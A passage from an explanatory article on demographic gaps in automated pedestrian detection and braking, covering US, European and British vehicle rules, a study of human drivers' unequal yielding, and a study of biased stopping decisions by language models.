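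This argument has some merit. Commercial and open-source detectors use similar kinds of network, and a manufacturer's training images may also contain few children and few darker-skinned people at night. A child covers fewer pixels than an adult in any camera's image. The reflective-clothing failures affected cars from several manufacturers, so production systems can share a weakness that none of their makers had publicized.

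But the general and specialised detectors that Li and colleagues tested mostly had skin-tone gaps in opposite directions, so knowing that a car's software is derived from one of these eight would not be enough to predict which group it misses more. The argument from a common origin is much stronger for age, because all eight missed children more often than adults.

A production system also differs in ways that affect who gets hit. AEB typically combines a forward-facing camera with radar, according to Automotive Dive. The manufacturer trains the software on its own images and sets its own confidence threshold, and the system works on video. In the 2023 tests, all six cars avoided the dummy at 60 km/h in daylight when it crossed in front of the middle of the car. A car that missed about half of all nearby pedestrians, as the specialised detectors did, could hardly have achieved that result.

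Commercial systems therefore probably have an age gap, though its size is unknown. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the systems have a skin-tone gap. Zhang's other demand, that manufacturers publish how their systems perform, is justified whether or not a skin-tone gap exists.

### The American braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 is the first American rule to require pedestrian AEB. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, as in force in August 2026, applies to cars, vans and pickups up to 4,536 kg. The system must work for pedestrians when the vehicle is travelling between 10 and 73 km/h, and in the tests the car must not touch the dummy.

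The night tests take place at 0.2 lux or less, roughly moonlight, once with low beams and once with high beams. Hyundai's American technical centre objected that 82% of pedestrian deaths happen in urban areas, which usually have street lamps. NHTSA kept the darker test, reasoning that a system that works in the dark should also work under street lamps. This is plausible but not certain, because at 20 lux one of the cars Kidd and Spivey tested braked less for a white outfit than for a black one.

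The standard requires the car to avoid hitting the dummy but sets no separate requirement for how well its software detects people. The carmaker FCA had suggested testing the sensors and software separately from the brakes. NHTSA declined, partly because the purpose of the rule is to avoid collisions. Manufacturers can meet the standard with better software, headlights, sensors or brakes. A pass does not show how much distance the car had to spare, which is a disadvantage for anyone studying differences between groups. A car that detects one dummy at 40 metres and another at 20 may pass with both.

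The standard uses two dummies, an average-sized man and a child of six or seven. All the night tests use the man. The child is used only in a daytime test, where it steps out from behind parked cars. The standard therefore doesn't test whether cars detect children, the group with the best-documented gap, in the dark, when most pedestrian deaths occur.

Several organisations asked NHTSA for a dummy representing a small woman. The agency answered that it knew of no technical specification for one, and that the two existing dummies represent pedestrians reasonably well. It also cited a comment by IIHS that the evidence does not show that current systems are tuned only to the adult male dummy. NHTSA turned down requests for dummies with wheelchairs or canes for lack of research. The dummies are also unheated, so they give a thermal camera little of the contrast that makes a living person stand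 out.

Many members of the public wrote that people with dark skin were especially vulnerable. NHTSA agreed that sensors should detect skin tones other than light ones, but pointed out that the commenters had supplied no data showing that current systems fail to do so. It encouraged manufacturers to consider all pedestrians and the various colours they wear. The standard allows the dummies' skin to be any colour in a range from very dark to very light, taken from an international specification for cyclist dummies.

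The standard allows a range of skin colours for the dummy but does not require a car to pass with both a light and a dark one. The dummy always wears a long-sleeved black shirt, blue trousers and black shoes. Only its face and hands show any skin, so even a direct comparison would reveal little about people with bare arms and legs. The small number of test runs also limits what the results can show. If a car avoids the dummy five times out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

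The standard sets a minimum level of performance for two body sizes by day and one at night, but it does not limit differences between groups.

The compliance date may also change. The standard applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving these dates to 2031 and 2032. Despite its title, the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, which is open for comment for 60 days after publication. According to the agency, the technology has advanced less than expected, and 2025 model-year cars still have trouble at high speed and in low light. In the 2023 tests, the Corolla passed every pedestrian scenario, which suggests that the standard is demanding but achievable.

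Opponents of the delay include Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called it unnecessary in a statement quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. A court challenge to the standard is on hold, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the change.

By contrast, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2026, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, would fix the deadline at September 2029 and order a revised standard. The revised standard would require AEB to work in low light and respond to vulnerable road users across "the entire range of colors and complexions presented by skin, clothing, and protective gear". This is the most direct attempt to put skin tone into an American vehicle standard. It would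 still not require equal performance, since a car that responds to everyone, but later to some than to others, arguably satisfies the wording. The revised standard also might not apply until about four and a half years after the bill became law.

All of this concerns emergency braking in ordinary cars. The United States has no comparable performance standard for self-driving vehicles. As a first step, NHTSA plans to ask the public how to assess these vehicles.

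### Rules in Europe and Britain

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, uses adult and child dummies built to the same international specifications as the American ones. It uses street lamps in its night tests, and several companies wanted NHTSA to do the same. A car that performs poorly loses points but can still be sold. Euro NCAP scores performance in each scenario and does not compare demographic groups.

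UN Regulation No. 152 sets the legal minimum in Europe. Many manufacturers and suppliers urged NHTSA to adopt its approach, which is more lenient about switching the system off and, at higher speeds, requires the car only to slow down, not to avoid contact. Its early versions test pedestrian braking only in daylight. The regulation has no requirements on skin tone and no limit on differences between groups.

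Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for safer roads overall. Both aims concern average safety, so a vehicle could meet them while protecting adults better than children. The Equality Act 2010 requires ministers, like other public bodies, to consider the effects on people of different ages, sexes and races when they write the principles, but it does not require them to eliminate differences in those effects.

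The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training data for bias. But it largely exempts vehicles that need EU type approval. For these, the European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act therefore does not directly require manufacturers to test pedestrian detectors in ordinary cars for gaps between groups.

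The exemption also affects the data an auditor may use. EU data protection law restricts the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, which skin-tone labels may do. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards and if other data, such as synthetic images, are not enough. This part of the Act does not apply directly to vehicles, so a carmaker cannot simply rely on it to label skin tone in its street videos. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the permission to AI systems in general. Age and sex are not specially protected categories, so the law is less of an obstacle to auditing the gap between children and adults.

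### Seeing a person and stopping for them

A car can also detect a pedestrian and still fail to give way, as human drivers often do. For UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias* (2025), researchers recorded more than 1,000 hours of video at two intersections in Austin. Students coded over 20,000 crossings, including more than 3,000 that involved a direct interaction with a driver, and judged skin tone on the Monk scale. Drivers were less likely to yield to men, to people with darker skin and to people who appeared to be homeless.

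Drivers yielded less often to darker-skinned and apparently homeless people even after the researchers accounted for the fact that these groups more often crossed outside the crosswalk or against the signal. But the results may not apply to the whole city, because both intersections were on university property and the students inferred homelessness from signs such as shopping carts and worn clothing.

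Chandra Bhat, who led the project, warns that a driverless car trained on this footage would yield in the same unequal way. The warning applies to software that learns to drive by imitating human drivers, because their decisions are its training data. It doesn't apply to a detector, which learns where people are from ground-truth boxes that are the same whether or not the driver stopped.

Language models could learn similar habits from text. Some researchers use them, or vision-language models, which also process images, to make driving decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pedestrian's described or apparent group changes the decision. Zhang, who made the claim about commercial systems, and Brandão, who compared 33 older detectors, are both co-authors.

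For the language models, the researchers turned street images into 3,157 short descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross. They made copies that differed only in a stated characteristic, such as sex, skin tone or disability, and asked each model whether the car should stop. The answer was almost always yes for Llama-3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 had a median stopping rate of about 70%. Its rate was 92% when the text gave no gender, but only 61% when the pedestrian was described as female.

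All four models stopped less often for pedestrians described as paralysed. Qwen-3 stopped for them in only 10% of cases and Llama-3.1 in 95%. The models may have treated a paralysed person trying to walk across the road as a contradiction and predicted that nobody would cross. That would explain the result without prejudice, but a car that stopped less often would still put wheelchair users at greater risk.

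Some of the other differences are tiny. GPT-4o's stopping rates for different religions differed by about half a percentage point, which is statistically significant only because there are thousands of descriptions. There are also many pairs to compare. Thirteen disability labels and the original text make 91, and at a significance threshold of 0.05, four or five of them would appear significant by chance if the model treated everyone alike.

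The test for vision-language models is weaker because nobody can photograph the same scene with only the pedestrian's skin tone changed. Yoldas and colleagues instead selected images that the model had classified as showing a pedestrian who wanted to cross and could do so safely only if the car stopped. They then asked the model, in separate questions, whether the car should stop and which group the pedestrian belonged to. Qwen-2.5-VL answered that the car should stop for 7% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and for none of those it classified as dark-skinned.

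This resembles the behaviour of drivers in Austin, but the difference could also come from the darkness of the image. A model may classify a dimly lit person as dark-skinned and also miss the need to stop. The models' median stopping rates ranged from 1% to 30% even though they had just classified stopping as necessary, so they are unfit to drive a car.

The direction of the differences also varied. Qwen-3-VL stopped more often for women than for men, as the Austin drivers did, and SPHINX stopped for 20% of the people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as White. The models respond to group membership, but only some respond as human drivers do. They are also small or dated and were not trained for driving, so the results are a reason to test newer systems but can't be used to predict how those systems will behave.

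Removing demographic details before a model decides whether to stop might help, since most models stopped more often without them. This takes some care, because the model that wrote the descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender in 258 of 3,346 cases without being prompted to.

Unequal detection and unequal yielding need different remedies, but they can look the same to a pedestrian because in both cases the car fails to slow down. The car's records can show which one happened. For example, if the software had been tracking the person for two seconds before the car drove on, a better camera would not have helped.
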